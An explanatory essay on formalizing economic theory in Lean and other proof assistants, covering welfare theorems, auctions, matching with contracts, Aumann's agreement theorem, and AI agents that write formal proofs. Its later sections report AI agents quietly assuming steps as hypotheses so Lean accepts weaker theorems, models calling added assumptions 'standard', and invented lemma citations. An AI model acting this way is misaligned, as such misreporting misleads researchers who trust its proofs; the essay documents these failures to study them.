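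They found that textbook definitions differ. Mas-Colell and co-authors define local non-satiation by distance, as above, while Jehle and Reny use a ball around the bundle. Proving the two definitions equivalent in Isabelle took little manual work. Starr's textbook omits the condition and assumes instead that consumers always prefer more to less. This assumption does not imply local non-satiation in every model. If apples are the only good and nobody can consume more than 50, a consumer with 50 apples has no better bundle nearby, even if they always prefer more apples to fewer. Kaliszyk and Parsert's lemma therefore requires that whenever a bundle is possible, every larger bundle is possible too. Anyone using a result from one book in another book's model has to check this condition.

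Kaliszyk and Parsert also found assumptions that the theorem does not need. The Arrow-Debreu model, the standard model with firms, requires sets of possible bundles and production plans to be convex, so that any mixture of two possible plans is also possible. The proof does not use convexity. The theorem therefore covers a firm that must build a whole factory or none, provided that an equilibrium exists. They suspect that textbooks include convexity because some of them go on to prove that an equilibrium exists.

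The formal theorem states two hypotheses, local non-satiation and equilibrium, and inherits others from the surrounding module, where Isabelle lets users fix assumptions once for many theorems. The inherited assumptions are that prices are positive, there are finitely many consumers, numerical utilities represent their preferences, and consumers own all the firms. The whole development is 1,818 lines long.

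### Auctions and games

Kaliszyk and Parsert represent a preference as a set of pairs of bundles, a style they took from earlier work on auctions. They found that sets kept their definitions closer to the economics literature. Manfred Kerber, Christoph Lange and Colin Rowat ran the ForMaRE project (formal mathematical reasoning in economics), which produced an "Auction Theory Toolbox" in 2013. With Marco Caminati, they then examined whether set theory or Isabelle's native higher-order logic was better for expressing auction concepts.

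Game theory had even fewer formalizations. Stéphane Le Roux's 2009 work in Coq, one of the few that Kaliszyk and Parsert could cite, proves that games in which players move in turn always have an equilibrium exactly when the players' preferences contain no cycles. If a player prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a game consisting of their single choice among the three has no equilibrium, because they would always rather have another option. If there are no cycles, one can extend each player's preferences to a complete ranking and find an equilibrium by working backwards from the last moves. In 2017 Alexander Bagnall, Samuel Merten and Gordon Stewart published a Coq library for algorithmic game theory.

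Most definitions in game theory ask what happens if one player changes strategy while the others keep theirs. Bei and colleagues express this in a few lines of Lean:

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `structure StrategicGame (N : Type*) (U : Type*) where` | A game has players N and possible payoffs U, and consists of the next two items |
| `strategy : N → Type*` | Each player has a collection of strategies, which can differ between players |
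| `payoff : ((i : N) → strategy i) → N → U` | Once every player has a strategy, each player gets a payoff |
| `(profile : G.Profile) (i : N) (s' : G.strategy i)` | A deviation starts from a profile (here, one strategy for each player), a player i and a new strategy s′ for that player |
| `Function.update profile i s'` | The result is the same profile with i's strategy replaced by s′ |

Suppose two firms can each set a high or a low price, and both set a high one. If the first firm deviates to a low price, the strategy profile changes from (high, high) to (low, high). A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player can get a higher payoff by deviating. In Lean, the type of the new strategy s′ depends on the player i who deviates, so Lean rejects a deviation in which a player uses a strategy that only another player has.

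The definition allows infinitely many players and payoffs that cannot be compared, and Bei and colleagues leave stronger assumptions to the theorems that need them. Nash equilibrium requires payoffs to be ordered, and theorems that an equilibrium exists usually require finiteness as well. The only extra requirement for a deviation is a way to tell whether two players are the same, so that Lean can replace the right player's strategy.

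The theorem about second-price auctions is that honest bidding is a bidder's best strategy, meaning that switching to their true value v never lowers their payoff, whatever everyone bids. Let m be the highest bid from anyone else. If v is above m, an honest bid wins and earns v − m, and any other bid either earns the same or loses and earns nothing. If v is below m, an honest bid earns nothing, and a bid high enough to win would cost more than the object is worth to the bidder. If v equals m, the bidder's payoff is zero whether or not they win, so the rule for breaking ties makes no difference.

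Changing an auction's rules can easily remove the incentive to bid honestly. Kaliszyk and Parsert mention that Google thought its advertising auction generalized the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, an extension of the second-price auction to many items under which honesty is always a best strategy. Economists later showed that it did not. In Google's design, the highest bidder got the best slot and paid the second-highest bid for each click, the second-highest bidder got the next slot and paid the third-highest bid, and so on. Suppose two slots bring 100 and 80 clicks an hour, and three advertisers value a click at $10, $6 and $2. If all bid honestly, the first advertiser pays $6 a click and earns $4 × 100 = $400 an hour. By bidding $5 instead, the first advertiser would get the second slot at $2 a click and earn $8 × 80 = $640.

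### Two libraries called EconCSLib

Language models let small groups attempt more formalization. Both projects named *EconCSLib* use them to write Lean. In Bei and colleagues' project, people choose and check the definitions and main statements, and AI tools help with the proofs. Garg instead gives a research paper to an AI agent, which writes the definitions and statements as well as the proofs.

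Bei and colleagues want economists to use their library as mathematicians use Mathlib. A definition of preferences, for example, should serve voting, auctions and matching alike. The library's 40,000 or more lines add no axioms of their own and cover a wide range of results, including:

- VCG and Roger Myerson's auction for maximizing a seller's expected revenue
- the Gale–Shapley algorithm, which matches two groups, such as students and colleges, so that no student and college would both rather have each other than their assigned match
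- two procedures for dividing a cake fairly
- a result of the kind Ernst Zermelo proved about chess, that either one side can force a win or both can force a draw

The library's coverage is uneven. It has the main definitions for cooperative games, in which players form coalitions, but the Bondareva–Shapley theorem is still to be formalized. That theorem gives the exact conditions under which the gains can be divided so that no coalition would do better by breaking away.

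In their experience, AI tools are very good at filling in short proofs and at repairing old proofs after someone changes a definition. The tools are less reliable at choosing definitions, and may produce one that misses the intended concept or that nobody can reuse. A poor definition does more harm in a library than in a single proof, because it affects every later result that builds on it.

The library's statement of the open EFX problem, on dividing goods without envy, covers every finite, non-empty group of agents, every finite set of goods and all non-negative additive values. A simple "sorry" in place of the proof would commit the library to one answer, and nobody knows whether the answer is yes or no. Bei and colleagues therefore plan to adopt a device from another collection, Formal Conjectures, and write the problem as:

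`answer(sorry) ↔ (an EFX allocation always exists)`

A solver has to replace the placeholder with true or false and then prove that this answer is equivalent to the statement in question. Somebody still has to check the answer, because a program could fill the placeholder with the statement itself, and the equivalence would then hold trivially without settling the question.

Other problems need more definitions before they can be stated. One concerns how well a fast algorithm can approximate the best division of goods, and stating it requires the library's definitions of randomized algorithms, expected welfare and the queries an algorithm may put to each agent. People and AI systems can then add partial results that use the same definitions.

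Garg's library grows one paper at a time. The 20 papers completed by July 2026 and four partial ones took up 986,391 lines of Lean. Fourteen of the 20 were his own, which made misunderstandings easier for him to spot. The other six included David Gale and Lloyd Shapley's 1962 paper on stable matching and the 2007 paper by Benjamin Edelman and co-authors that analysed Google's auction. When an agent expects other papers to need a result, it moves the result to a shared library. The shared library held most of the work for Gale and Shapley's paper, so the paper's own folder had only 388 lines in July 2026.

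Garg's project had about 25 times as many lines of code as Bei and colleagues', but line count is a poor measure of how much economics each covers. Garg calls his own code a form of "AI slop", bloated and messier than people would write. His agents may also define a basic concept such as convexity in the shared library without a person checking the definition, whereas Bei and colleagues check theirs.

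He wrote no Lean himself, but the early papers needed a lot of supervision. Between April 23 and June 6 he sent more than 2,000 prompts, many of them just "continue" or "keep going". He later turned his corrections into standing instructions, and an agent can now work overnight without help.

By June 5, with 13 papers complete and about five in progress, the agents had used 22.8 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. At OpenAI's listed rates, that would have cost $16,416, or between $900 and $1,300 a paper, depending on whether one counts the unfinished ones. Garg did not pay this because OpenAI gave him a subscription. About 97% of the tokens were text the model was rereading, which accounted for two-thirds of the cost. The estimate excludes the faster mode he often used, which would have roughly doubled the price. He hopes costs will fall as agents find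 more of what they need in the shared library.

The project, now called *AppliedModelingLib*, has nearly doubled its number of complete papers and extends well beyond economics. Its shared probability code has grown from 76,470 lines in July to 197,122, and *Applied Modeling Lib* lists another 151,201 lines on queueing.

Both Garg and Bei's team regard their projects as complementary. Garg's agents already prefer definitions from human-curated libraries, and he hopes to add the team's definitions to these. His papers could in turn show which definitions economists use most.

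A third library, EconLib, comes from Axiom, a company that builds AI systems for writing Lean proofs. *Economists have been teaching an unproven proof for 50 years* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported on June 1 that the Harvard economist Scott Kominers was co-leading the library and that it would soon be public and open to contributions. Its first announced result was a formalization of Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem on common knowledge. Kominers hopes it will make clear which economic models lie behind the statistics used in merger cases. Brian Albrecht, an antitrust economist with no connection to Axiom, would welcome such a library but doubts it would settle the big disputes in court, which are usually about which firms compete with each other.

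It is unclear whether EconLib has been released. Lean FRO's timeline lists it under June, but on November 4 the menu on Axiom Math's website listed three formalizations, all in pure mathematics. The company published *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a 16-million-line library of algebraic geometry, that day.

### Financial markets

Some results about markets need little more than algebra. Dessalvi, Bartoletti and Lluch-Lafuente (2026), in *A Formal Approach to AMM Fee Mechanisms with Lean 4*, studied automated market makers, programs that trade one crypto token for another from their own reserves. If the reserves are r₀ and r₁, a trader who pays x of the first token receives

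y = φr₁x / (r₀ + φx)

of the second. The number φ is the share of the payment that counts towards the trade, so φ = 1 means no fee. With reserves of 40 and 60 and φ = 0.997, a payment of 10 buys 11.97 tokens. Without a fee it would buy 12.

When there is a fee, a trader provably gets more from one large trade than from two smaller ones with the same total. With reserves of 400 and 600, a trader who pays 100 at once gets 119.712 tokens, and one who pays 40 and then 60 gets 119.696. The fee on the first payment stays in the reserve, which makes the price slightly worse for the second.

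For the same reason, the familiar advice to profit from a gap between the program's exchange rate and the outside rate by trading until the two match holds only without fees. With a fee, the trader should go a little further. In an example where φ = 0.9, trading until the rates match earns 31.098, and paying in another 0.3 tokens raises this to 31.138. Dessalvi and colleagues give a formula for the best trade and prove that there is only one. Their Lean code is about 3,500 lines long.

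Most of mathematical finance needs heavier machinery, because it treats prices as random paths in continuous time. Coelho's *formal-mathfin* (2026) is a Lean library that records 804 results from this literature, among them the Black–Scholes formula for the price of an option. Its most unusual feature is a label on each entry that records how much the proof establishes. The library proves 766 results in full and restates 18 from other libraries. The remaining 20 are "reduced cores", which prove less than the results they are named after. (The library's summary counts 19, but the total comes to 804 only with 20.)

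Six of the reduced cores are special cases. For instance, the library checks a formula for an option on the better of two assets only when the price of exercising it is zero. Three others assume an important step. The other 11 assume the conclusion by building it into a definition. This is like defining a "fair market" as a market together with a proof that its prices are fair, and then proving that every fair market has fair prices. Lean would accept the proof, which would contain no "sorry" and no unusual axiom, so a reader would have to check the definition to notice that the theorem was empty.

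The labels depend on the judgment of whoever assigns them, but the 20 entries are useful to anyone who searches the library by name. One of them is the general form of Girsanov's theorem, which describes how a random path behaves when the probabilities change. A user who looks it up can see that the library fully proves only a restricted version.

### Where formalization is hard

Garg finds Lean better suited to discrete mathematics than to the continuous probability that many economics papers use. *formal-mathfin* shows one reason in its treatment of the fundamental theorem of asset pricing. Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $120 or $90 tomorrow, and there is no interest. If those outcomes have probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, the share's expected value tomorrow is $100, the same as its price today. According to the theorem, such probabilities exist exactly when nobody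 can make money without risk.

With several trading days, the proof must choose probabilities for each day and each possible history of prices. If there are finitely many histories, it can choose them one by one. If prices can take any value, there are infinitely many histories, and the choices must also be measurable, meaning that they vary with the history regularly enough to combine into one overall probability. A textbook can cite a standard theorem for this. Coelho's library does not have that theorem yet, so it proves the finite case in full and assumes the selection step in the general case.

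Other difficulties come from events with probability zero, which are easy to overlook. Suppose a buyer values an object at some number v between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and its price is 1/2. Buying whenever v is above 1/2 maximizes the buyer's expected gain, but it is not the only best strategy. A buyer who follows this rule except when v is exactly 0.7 has the same expected gain, because the chance that v is exactly 0.7 is zero. The best strategy is unique only "up to measure zero", meaning that every best strategy agrees with this one except on a set of values whose total probability is zero.

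Economists often leave that qualification out because their readers assume it. Garg's agents got stuck several times trying to prove the stronger, literal statement, and now have instructions to start from the weaker one. Even so, Garg's formalizations of a paper on surge pricing for drivers and another on optional admissions tests each took well over 100,000 lines, much of it to define and prove equilibria up to measure zero.

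Proofs that an equilibrium exists usually need a fixed-point theorem. The best known is L. E. J. Brouwer's: if a continuous function maps a solid ball, or any similar shape, into itself, it has a fixed point, which is a point it maps to itself. To apply this to market prices, one can define a function that takes a list of prices, raises those of goods in short supply, and then rescales the list. At a fixed point, no good is in short supply. But the function may not be continuous if a firm must build a whole factory or none, because the firm's output jumps at some price. Assuming convexity rules out such jumps, so the assumption is important for existence even though it is redundant for the welfare theorem.

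Kaliszyk and Parsert left proving that a market equilibrium exists to future work. Bei and colleagues have since formalized proofs of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and two related theorems, but in June their library still listed market equilibrium as a target.

Computational complexity is hard to formalize for a different reason. A function in Lean is a mathematical object with no running time, so a claim that an algorithm is fast requires a formal model of computation in which to count its steps. A claim that no fast algorithm exists must also cover every possible program. Two of Garg's four partial papers in July, one on auctions for bundles of goods and one on dividing indivisible goods, lacked results of this kind.

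When a standard result is missing from Lean's libraries, Garg can wait for somebody to add it, have his agents prove it, work around it or assume it. For those two papers he assumed it and marked them as partial, even though his agents had proved that the auction was truthful and that its method for choosing winners came within a known factor of the best outcome.

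## Unstated assumptions that formalization brings out

Garg's agents labelled the complexity results they assumed, so readers can see what the theorems depend on. Many published proofs also use premises that their authors never wrote down.

Suppose a paper studies a shop with one customer, who buys if the price is below $10. The proof begins, "Let p be the price that maximizes revenue." No such price exists. At $10 the customer leaves, and for any price below $10 there is a slightly higher one that earns more. The proof assumes that a best price exists, which would be true if the customer also bought at exactly $10.

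Unstated assumptions differ from errors in the proof, which can't be repaired by adding a premise the author took for granted. They also differ from doubtful modelling assumptions that are stated openly, such as the paper's assumption that the customer will pay any price below $10. Real customers may refuse a price they think unfair, but the theorem doesn't cover them, and Lean will accept it.

In Lean, anyone who wants to reason about the best price has to prove that one exists. Until they do, Lean lists this as an open goal and the theorem stays unfinished. If the claim follows from the stated assumptions, the published proof only skipped a step, as Geanakoplos's proof of Arrow's theorem did. If it doesn't, the user can add the claim as a hypothesis, which narrows the theorem, or look for a proof that avoids it. Which case applies is not always obvious. While formalizing a paper on surge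 pricing, one of Garg's agents wrote long stretches of proof to handle a possible zero denominator because it had not detected that the paper's assumptions ruled this out.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

In 1976 Robert Aumann asked whether two people who start with the same beliefs and then receive different information can agree to disagree. Something is common knowledge between them if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) states his answer for two people with a common prior, meaning that they assigned the same probabilities before receiving any information. If it is common knowledge that the first now gives an event E probability p and the second gives it probability q, then p = q.

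For example, suppose there are four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, and E happens in states 1 and 4. Ann learns only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Bob learns only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}. These sets are their information cells. In state 1, Ann gives E probability 1/2 and Bob gives it 1/3. Each also knows the other's number, so they know they disagree. But Bob's number is not common knowledge. In state 1, Bob can't rule out state 3. In state 3, Ann couldn't rule out state 4, where Bob would be certain of E.

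The proof uses the common-knowledge cell C, the smallest set of states that contains the true state and is both a union of Ann's cells and a union of Bob's cells. In the example, C contains all four states. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds at every state in C. P denotes the common prior.

1. If Ann's probability p is common knowledge, she has the same probability in each of her cells within C. For each such cell A, P(E and A) = p × P(A).
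2. Adding up over her cells, P(E and C) = p × P(C).
3. By the same argument for Bob, P(E and C) = q × P(C).
4. Dividing by P(C), p = q.

In the example, Bob's probability is 1/3 in a cell with probability 3/4 and 1 in a cell with probability 1/4. The weighted average is 1/2, the same as Ann's probability. If his probability were the same in both cells, it would have to be 1/2.

These four lines take for granted that C has a probability, that this probability is the sum of the probabilities of C's cells, and that it is not zero. Green (2010) writes in *Events Concerning Knowledge* that Aumann assumed each person has a countable number of cells (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), each with positive probability. C is then a countable union of cells, so it has a probability, which is the sum of theirs and is greater than zero. Someone formalizing the theorem in Aumann's setting has to write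 these steps out, but needs no new premise.

### An unproven proof?

*We Can't Agree to Disagree, Formally* (2026), by Ruiz Chen, Ben Eltschig, Scott Kominers, Ken Ono and Jujian Zhang, formalizes Aumann's theorem. Axiom Math's repository *Agree to Disagree* contains the team's inputs to the company's system, AxiomProver, and the Lean proofs it returned for two theorems. People then cleaned up the proof of Aumann's theorem by hand. The second theorem weakens common knowledge to common p-belief, which only requires each person to give the relevant facts a probability of at least p. The two people's probabilities for E can then differ, but the maximum difference shrinks as p approaches 1.

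"Assumption accounting", a term from the paper's subtitle, is a good name for recording which premises a proof uses and where. Part of this is automatic. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* turns Lean's list of foundational axioms into a test that fails if any of the project's 56 declarations starts to depend on a different set of them. Economic premises, such as a common prior, appear as hypotheses or inside definitions and take more work. The formalizer has to remove or weaken them one at a time and check whether the proof still holds.

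Logicians did this twenty years earlier for another of Aumann's theorems, which says that if the players' rationality is common knowledge, they will play the strategies found by working backwards from the last move of the game. In *The Inductive and Modal Proof Theory of Aumann's Theorem on Rationality*, Vestergaard, Lescanne and Ono (2006) traced the theorem's validity in part to the principle that whatever a player knows is true. They also proposed an alternative principle that leads to the same play without common knowledge of rationality.

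Lichtenberg's account in *Fortune* is misleading. He writes that Axiom's system flagged "an assumption Aumann stated but never actually proved", without saying what the assumption was, and that nobody had proved the theorem until Axiom did. A theorem is only a claim that its conclusion holds if its assumptions do, so its author doesn't have to prove the assumptions, and an assumption that Aumann stated was not hidden. The theorem also already had a proof, which is in an appendix to the textbook, and Green's draft proves more general versions.

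Kominers claims more modestly in the same article that the proof "was implicitly relying on more than people realized". When he told colleagues about the gap, they said that it made sense and that Aumann knew about it.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson heard a talk about the Lean proof at a Paris workshop for the theorem's fiftieth anniversary. In the comments on his blog post *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, he asked a reader who admired the formalization what it had taught that was not already well known. He pointed out that people had understood for half a century that the theorem needs a common prior and that people with different priors can agree to disagree. The reader, Michael Frank Martin, answered that the theorem needs less than a common prior. By his account, the formalization reduces the requirement to one equation: Ann's and Bob's priors must give E the same probability,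 conditional on C.

The four-line proof shows that the equation is correct. If Ann and Bob have different priors, steps 1 and 2 still prove that Ann's prior gives E probability p conditional on C, and step 3 proves that Bob's gives it probability q. So p equals q exactly when the two priors give E the same probability conditional on C. This premise is weaker than a common prior, but it only restates the theorem's conclusion, so nobody could check it without already knowing whether Ann and Bob agree. A common prior guarantees this agreement for every event before anyone has learned anything.

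A premise between the two is more useful. Suppose the central bank publicly announces a rate rise. Ann and Bob may have disagreed about how likely a rise was, but if they agreed on how likely everything else would be if one happened, the theorem still applies to them once they have heard the announcement. Tracking assumptions carefully brings out distinctions like this, which matter to anyone who applies the theorem to real disagreements. Aaronson's doubt is still reasonable, since a reader could work all of this out from the proof by hand.

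### Knowledge without a probability

Green asked what happens if each person's information partition has uncountably many cells. This is common in financial economics, where a trader's information may be a number from a continuous range in which each value has probability zero. Aumann's version of the theorem doesn't cover such traders. The theorem's best-known consequence in finance is that traders with a common prior cannot have common knowledge that they would all gain from a purely speculative trade.

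His example uses the numbers from 0 to 1 as states. Using the axiom of choice, one can construct a set X of numbers below 1/2 that is so irregular that it has no probability under any prior that spreads some of its weight over a continuous range. An agent can tell all states apart, except that they cannot distinguish each x in X from x + 1/2. The event "the state is at most 1/2" has a probability. The event that the agent knows this consists of the states that are at most 1/2 and not in X, so it has no probability. Green then adds a second agent, who learns the exact state if it is below 1/2 and otherwise learns only that it isn't. One common-knowledge cell then consists of X and every number from 1/2 to 1. It has no probability either, so step 2 of the proof is meaningless.

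Green repairs this by requiring each person's information to be a well-behaved function of the state, like a reading on an instrument. Every common-knowledge cell then has a probability, but that probability may be zero, and step 4 would then divide by zero. If there are countably many such cells, Green still proves that commonly known disagreement has probability zero, whereas Aumann had proved it impossible.

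With uncountably many common-knowledge cells, the usual axioms of set theory seem too weak to settle whether the theorem holds. Green proves it by adding an axiom called projective determinacy, and conjectures that the theorem is false under a different added axiom. A Lean formalization of Green's most general result would have to add a premise of this kind, since Lean's three usual axioms don't supply it.

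Kominers says nobody taught certain structures. If these are common-knowledge cells and their probabilities, Green had examined them by hand sixteen years earlier. Most economists read about Aumann's theorem in sources other than Green's draft, though, so a public Lean version could make the theorem's conditions easier to find.

Lean would be less likely to expose the flaw in a related principle about decisions rather than probabilities. The principle is that like-minded people make the same decision if they commonly know one another's decisions. Its usual proof argues that someone who would make the same decision in each of their cells within C would also make it if they knew only that the state was in C. Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum objected that nobody in the model could be in that state of knowledge. Aumann and Hart offer a corrected version in *Agreeing on Decisions*. Lean allows a function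 that assigns a decision to every set of states, so it could accept the original argument even if some of those decisions made no sense.

### What Garg's project found

Each finished paper in Garg's library has a validation report, in which the agent lists any added assumptions, changes to the proof and suspected mistakes. By July 2026 Garg had found minor bugs, unstated assumptions and true theorems with incorrect proofs, but no fatal mistake in any paper.

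The clearest hidden assumption is in a paper on rating systems that he wrote with Thomas Ma, Michael Bernstein and Ramesh Johari. A platform estimates a product's quality q, the chance that a buyer likes it, from t reviews combined with a prior guess. The prior has shape numbers α and β and a strength η. With s favourable reviews, the estimate is

(ηα + s) / (ηα + ηβ + t)

and its variance, which measures how much luck affects it, is

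t × q(1 − q) / (ηα + ηβ + t)²

According to the theorem, a stronger prior makes the variance strictly smaller. With α = β = 1, ten reviews and q = 0.8, raising η from 1 to 5 cuts the variance from about 0.011 to 0.004. But if every buyer likes the product (q = 1) or none does (q = 0), the variance is zero whatever the prior. The formal statement therefore adds the hypothesis 0 < q < 1, and separate entries for q = 0 and q = 1 show that the strict inequality fails without it. The missing hypothesis would not have misled any reader of the paper, since a product that every possible buyer likes is unrealistic.

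The other corrections are of several kinds:

| Paper | What the formalization turned up | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and co-authors on accuracy and diversity in recommendations (2024) | A printed bound lacks a factor of 2; the corrected bound is enough for the paper's result about the limit | Wrong statement, easily fixed |
| Goldberg, Hartline and Wright on auctions for digital goods (2001) | A limit on revenue needs the restriction to "monotone" auctions that appears in the 2006 journal version | Condition missing from the first version |
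| Lipton and co-authors on dividing indivisible goods (2004) | A proof that cuts an interval into pieces says to choose the smallest suitable endpoint where it needs the largest | Slip in the proof |
| Dong and co-authors on demographic prediction (2025) | One step of a proof is only a sketch; Lean proves the same theorem by a more direct route | Missing detail |
| Garg and co-authors on voting in continuous spaces (2019) | One theorem holds as printed under an explicit "full-space condition", and in a modified form otherwise | Condition added |

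The slip in the paper by Lipton and co-authors shows how literal a formal proof has to be. The procedure is meant to divide an interval into a few pieces, each worth at most a given amount to every player. Choosing the smallest endpoint that meets this limit, as the paper specifies, would give a piece of no length, so the procedure would never advance. A human reader would probably substitute "largest" without noticing.

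An agent can also add a hidden assumption. Garg's agents sometimes assumed an intermediate step instead of proving it, and Lean accepted the result because the step had become a hypothesis. The reports therefore sort the hypotheses by origin. For the ratings paper, they list four conditions of its theorems, four assumptions of its model and two additional hypotheses.

Garg is unsure what an author should do about such findings. Publishing an erratum for each would be correct by some standards, but he fears that so many errata would overwhelm the field. Writing to other researchers about small gaps in their papers is even more awkward.

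### Matching with contracts

John Hatfield and Paul Milgrom's 2005 paper *Matching with Contracts* had a more serious hidden assumption, which people found without a proof assistant. The paper generalizes Gale and Shapley's matching of students to colleges to a model where doctors and hospitals sign contracts that can also specify terms such as salary. An outcome is stable if no hospital and group of doctors would rather sign different contracts with one another. One of the main results is that a stable outcome always exists if hospitals treat contracts as substitutes, meaning that if a hospital rejects a contract from one set of offers, it still rejects that contract when more offers are added.

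In a 2013 comment, Orhan Aygün and Tayfun Sönmez showed that "Matching with Contracts" (2005) had implicitly assumed another condition, the irrelevance of rejected contracts. Under this condition, withdrawing an offer that a hospital would have rejected anyway does not change which offers it accepts. Without it, several of the paper's results fail, including the existence of a stable outcome.

One hospital and three doctors are enough to see why. Dana, Eli and Fay each want the job, on fixed terms, and the hospital chooses like this:

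| Applicants | Hospital hires |
|---|---|
| Any one doctor alone | That doctor |
| Dana and Eli | Dana |
| Eli and Fay | Eli |
| Fay and Dana | Fay |
| All three | Nobody |

These choices satisfy the substitutes condition, since each doctor loses to one of the others and is still rejected when all three apply. But no outcome is stable. If the hospital hires nobody, both it and Dana would prefer that it hire her. If it hires Dana, it would drop her for Fay, then Fay for Eli, and then Eli for Dana. The choices violate the missing condition because the hospital rejects all three doctors when they apply together but hires Eli if Dana withdraws.

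Hatfield and Milgrom's method lets the hospital choose from all the offers available to it, and in this example it chooses nobody. Their argument goes wrong when it infers from this that the hospital would also turn Dana down if hers were the only offer. The proof that the outcome is stable needs this step, which the missing condition would justify but the substitutes condition doesn't.

A hospital that ranks all possible sets of contracts and always picks the best one available satisfies the condition automatically. The hospital in the example can't have such a ranking, because it prefers Dana to Eli, Eli to Fay and Fay to Dana, as in Condorcet's cycle. Aygün and Sönmez traced the problem to an ambiguity in the original paper about whether a hospital's preferences or its choices are the starting point.

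Whether formalization would have exposed the condition depends on how the formalizer resolved that ambiguity. If the formal statement allowed any choices that satisfy the substitutes condition, the theorem would be false and the proof could not be completed. If it defined a hospital's choice as its top-ranked option, the condition would follow from the definition and the proof would succeed. The formalizer might then never notice that the theorem excludes institutions that choose by a written rule, such as one that reserves places for certain groups, when the rule's choices don't match any ranking.

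Some of the paper's other results also assume that a hospital never signs fewer contracts when it has more offers. Together with the substitutes condition, this assumption implies the missing condition. Suppose that a hospital rejects an offer and the offer is then withdrawn. By the substitutes condition, the hospital still accepts every contract it had accepted before. It can't accept more contracts than before from a smaller set, so its choice stays the same. Those results therefore don't need the missing condition added as an assumption, and a record of the assumptions behind each result would show this.

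### How common are serious mistakes?

The 20 papers that Garg had finished by July are a small and unusual sample. Three needed a change to a theorem as printed: the factor of 2, the strict inequality and the restriction to monotone auctions. None had a fatal error, but even if he had drawn the papers at random, that result would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with fatal errors in up to about 14% of all papers.

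The formalized papers were not a random sample. Besides his own 14, Garg chose prominent papers that many people had already read and built on, including some winners of a test-of-time award. People also formalized Aumann's and Arrow's theorems because they are famous. Such papers probably contain fewer serious mistakes than an ordinary article that had two or three referees and few readers since. But a wide readership doesn't always expose problems quickly. Hatfield and Milgrom's paper was among the most influential in its field, and eight years passed before the comment appeared.

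The count also depends on correct translation. As of July, people had reviewed only 10 of the 704 definitions and results in the 20 finished papers, and language models had judged the rest. If an agent had turned a false theorem into a true one without reporting it, the project would have recorded a success. A better estimate of the error rate would need papers drawn at random from a journal, formal statements checked by people who know the subject, and a published list of the papers that could not be formalized, with reasons.

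## Which errors in an AI's derivation a proof assistant catches

Garg's agents translated results that people had already published. AI systems now also derive new results in economic theory, sometimes for people who cannot check them.

A workshop in Rome in July 2026 covered work of this kind. The programme, Google Research's *AI-Driven Research in Econ-CS* (2026), lists talks on open problems in operations research, stable menus of public goods, and a trading procedure that randomly picks the buyer or the seller to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. An AI-guided evolutionary search had found a new bound on how well the trading procedure works.

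The AI's share of the work varies. An earlier paper on auctions allowed only rational numbers as bids because the proof of one theorem needed a countable set of possible bids. According to *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), Google's model extended the theorem to all real numbers, proposed an extension of a second theorem unprompted, and wrote up the technical details, with suggestions and minor corrections from people. For *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions* (2026), researchers used GPT-6 Astra and two other OpenAI models mainly to tune the numbers in their proofs. The models also proposed arguments that gave slightly better bounds, but the researchers left out those arguments because they were obscure and offered no new insight.

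The Princeton theorist Fedor Sandomirskiy reports a case in which AI worked more independently in Markus' Academy's *AI for Economic Theorists & Mathematicians Mini-Series* (2026). He ran a group of AI agents for 15 hours, instructing them to describe any obstacle that held them up for an hour and pass it to a better model. The agents settled a conjecture that he and his coauthors had worked on for a year and that two other leading models had failed to solve. The published summary doesn't name the conjecture, so outsiders have to rely on his account.

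Weinhold (2026), an applied economist, says in *How a Non-Theorist and Two AIs Proved a Theorem* that she cannot evaluate the proofs she produced. In her theorems, a conservation buyer competes with a farmer for land. If prices reflect what the land is worth to the farmer, the buyer does better to choose parcels with the most ecological value than those with the most ecological value per dollar. When she wrote in April, no human mathematician had reviewed the proofs.

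### Six kinds of error

Several researchers have recorded what goes wrong in such work. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, had AI systems design incentives for honest grading at universities. Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, asked models to check published papers that he knew to contain errors. Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, tested how well models write formal proofs. Between them and Weinhold, there are examples of six common errors:

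| Error | Example | Does kernel acceptance rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong algebra | Gemini printed a table of costs that adds up to 1.204 and gave the total as 1.472 (Weinhold) | Yes |
| Missing case | Every model tested at first endorsed a proof that overlooks an interest rate that rises without limit (Toda) | Yes |
| False lemma | Gemini claimed that a sequence that never settles down must keep making large jumps (Toda) | Yes |
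| Misapplied theorem | An agent used a method for eliciting honest reports where one of its assumptions failed (Koren) | Yes |
| Invented citation | Models cited lemmas that do not exist in Lean's library (Klingner and colleagues) | In the formal proof, yes; in the paper, no |
| Proof of a weaker claim | A result true on average appeared as one true in every sample (Koren) | No |

The false lemma appeared in a 1992 proof about debt and asset bubbles. A counterexample is the sequence sin(√t), which swings between −1 and 1 forever even though its steps from one period to the next shrink towards zero. Anyone formalizing the proof in Lean would have got stuck at this lemma, because it can't be proved. The theorem was still true, and ChatGPT found another proof.

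The misapplied theorem concerned peer prediction, which rewards people according to how well their reports predict someone else's. It works only if a person's private information helps predict the other report. The agent had scored instructors against a number unrelated to their private information, so they did best by ignoring what they knew and always reporting the average. In one test, always reporting the average scored −1.130 and honest reporting scored −1.348. Applying a theorem in Lean requires proving each of its hypotheses, and it would have been impossible to prove that the instructors' information helped predict this number.

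Lean reports an error when a proof uses an invented lemma such as `Padic.valuation_nonneg`. But it doesn't check the paper's bibliography or whether a result is new. In October 2025, people claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, when it had found solutions already in the literature.

The kernel protects least against a proof of a weaker claim than the one intended. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that models sometimes add an assumption and call it "standard" when they cannot prove a statement. Garg's agents sometimes did the same in Lean, which accepted the narrower theorems. Klingner and colleagues prevented this by taking only the proof from each model's answer and attaching it to their own copy of the statement. That works for a test, where somebody has already written the statement, but in new research the AI often writes both the statement and the proof.

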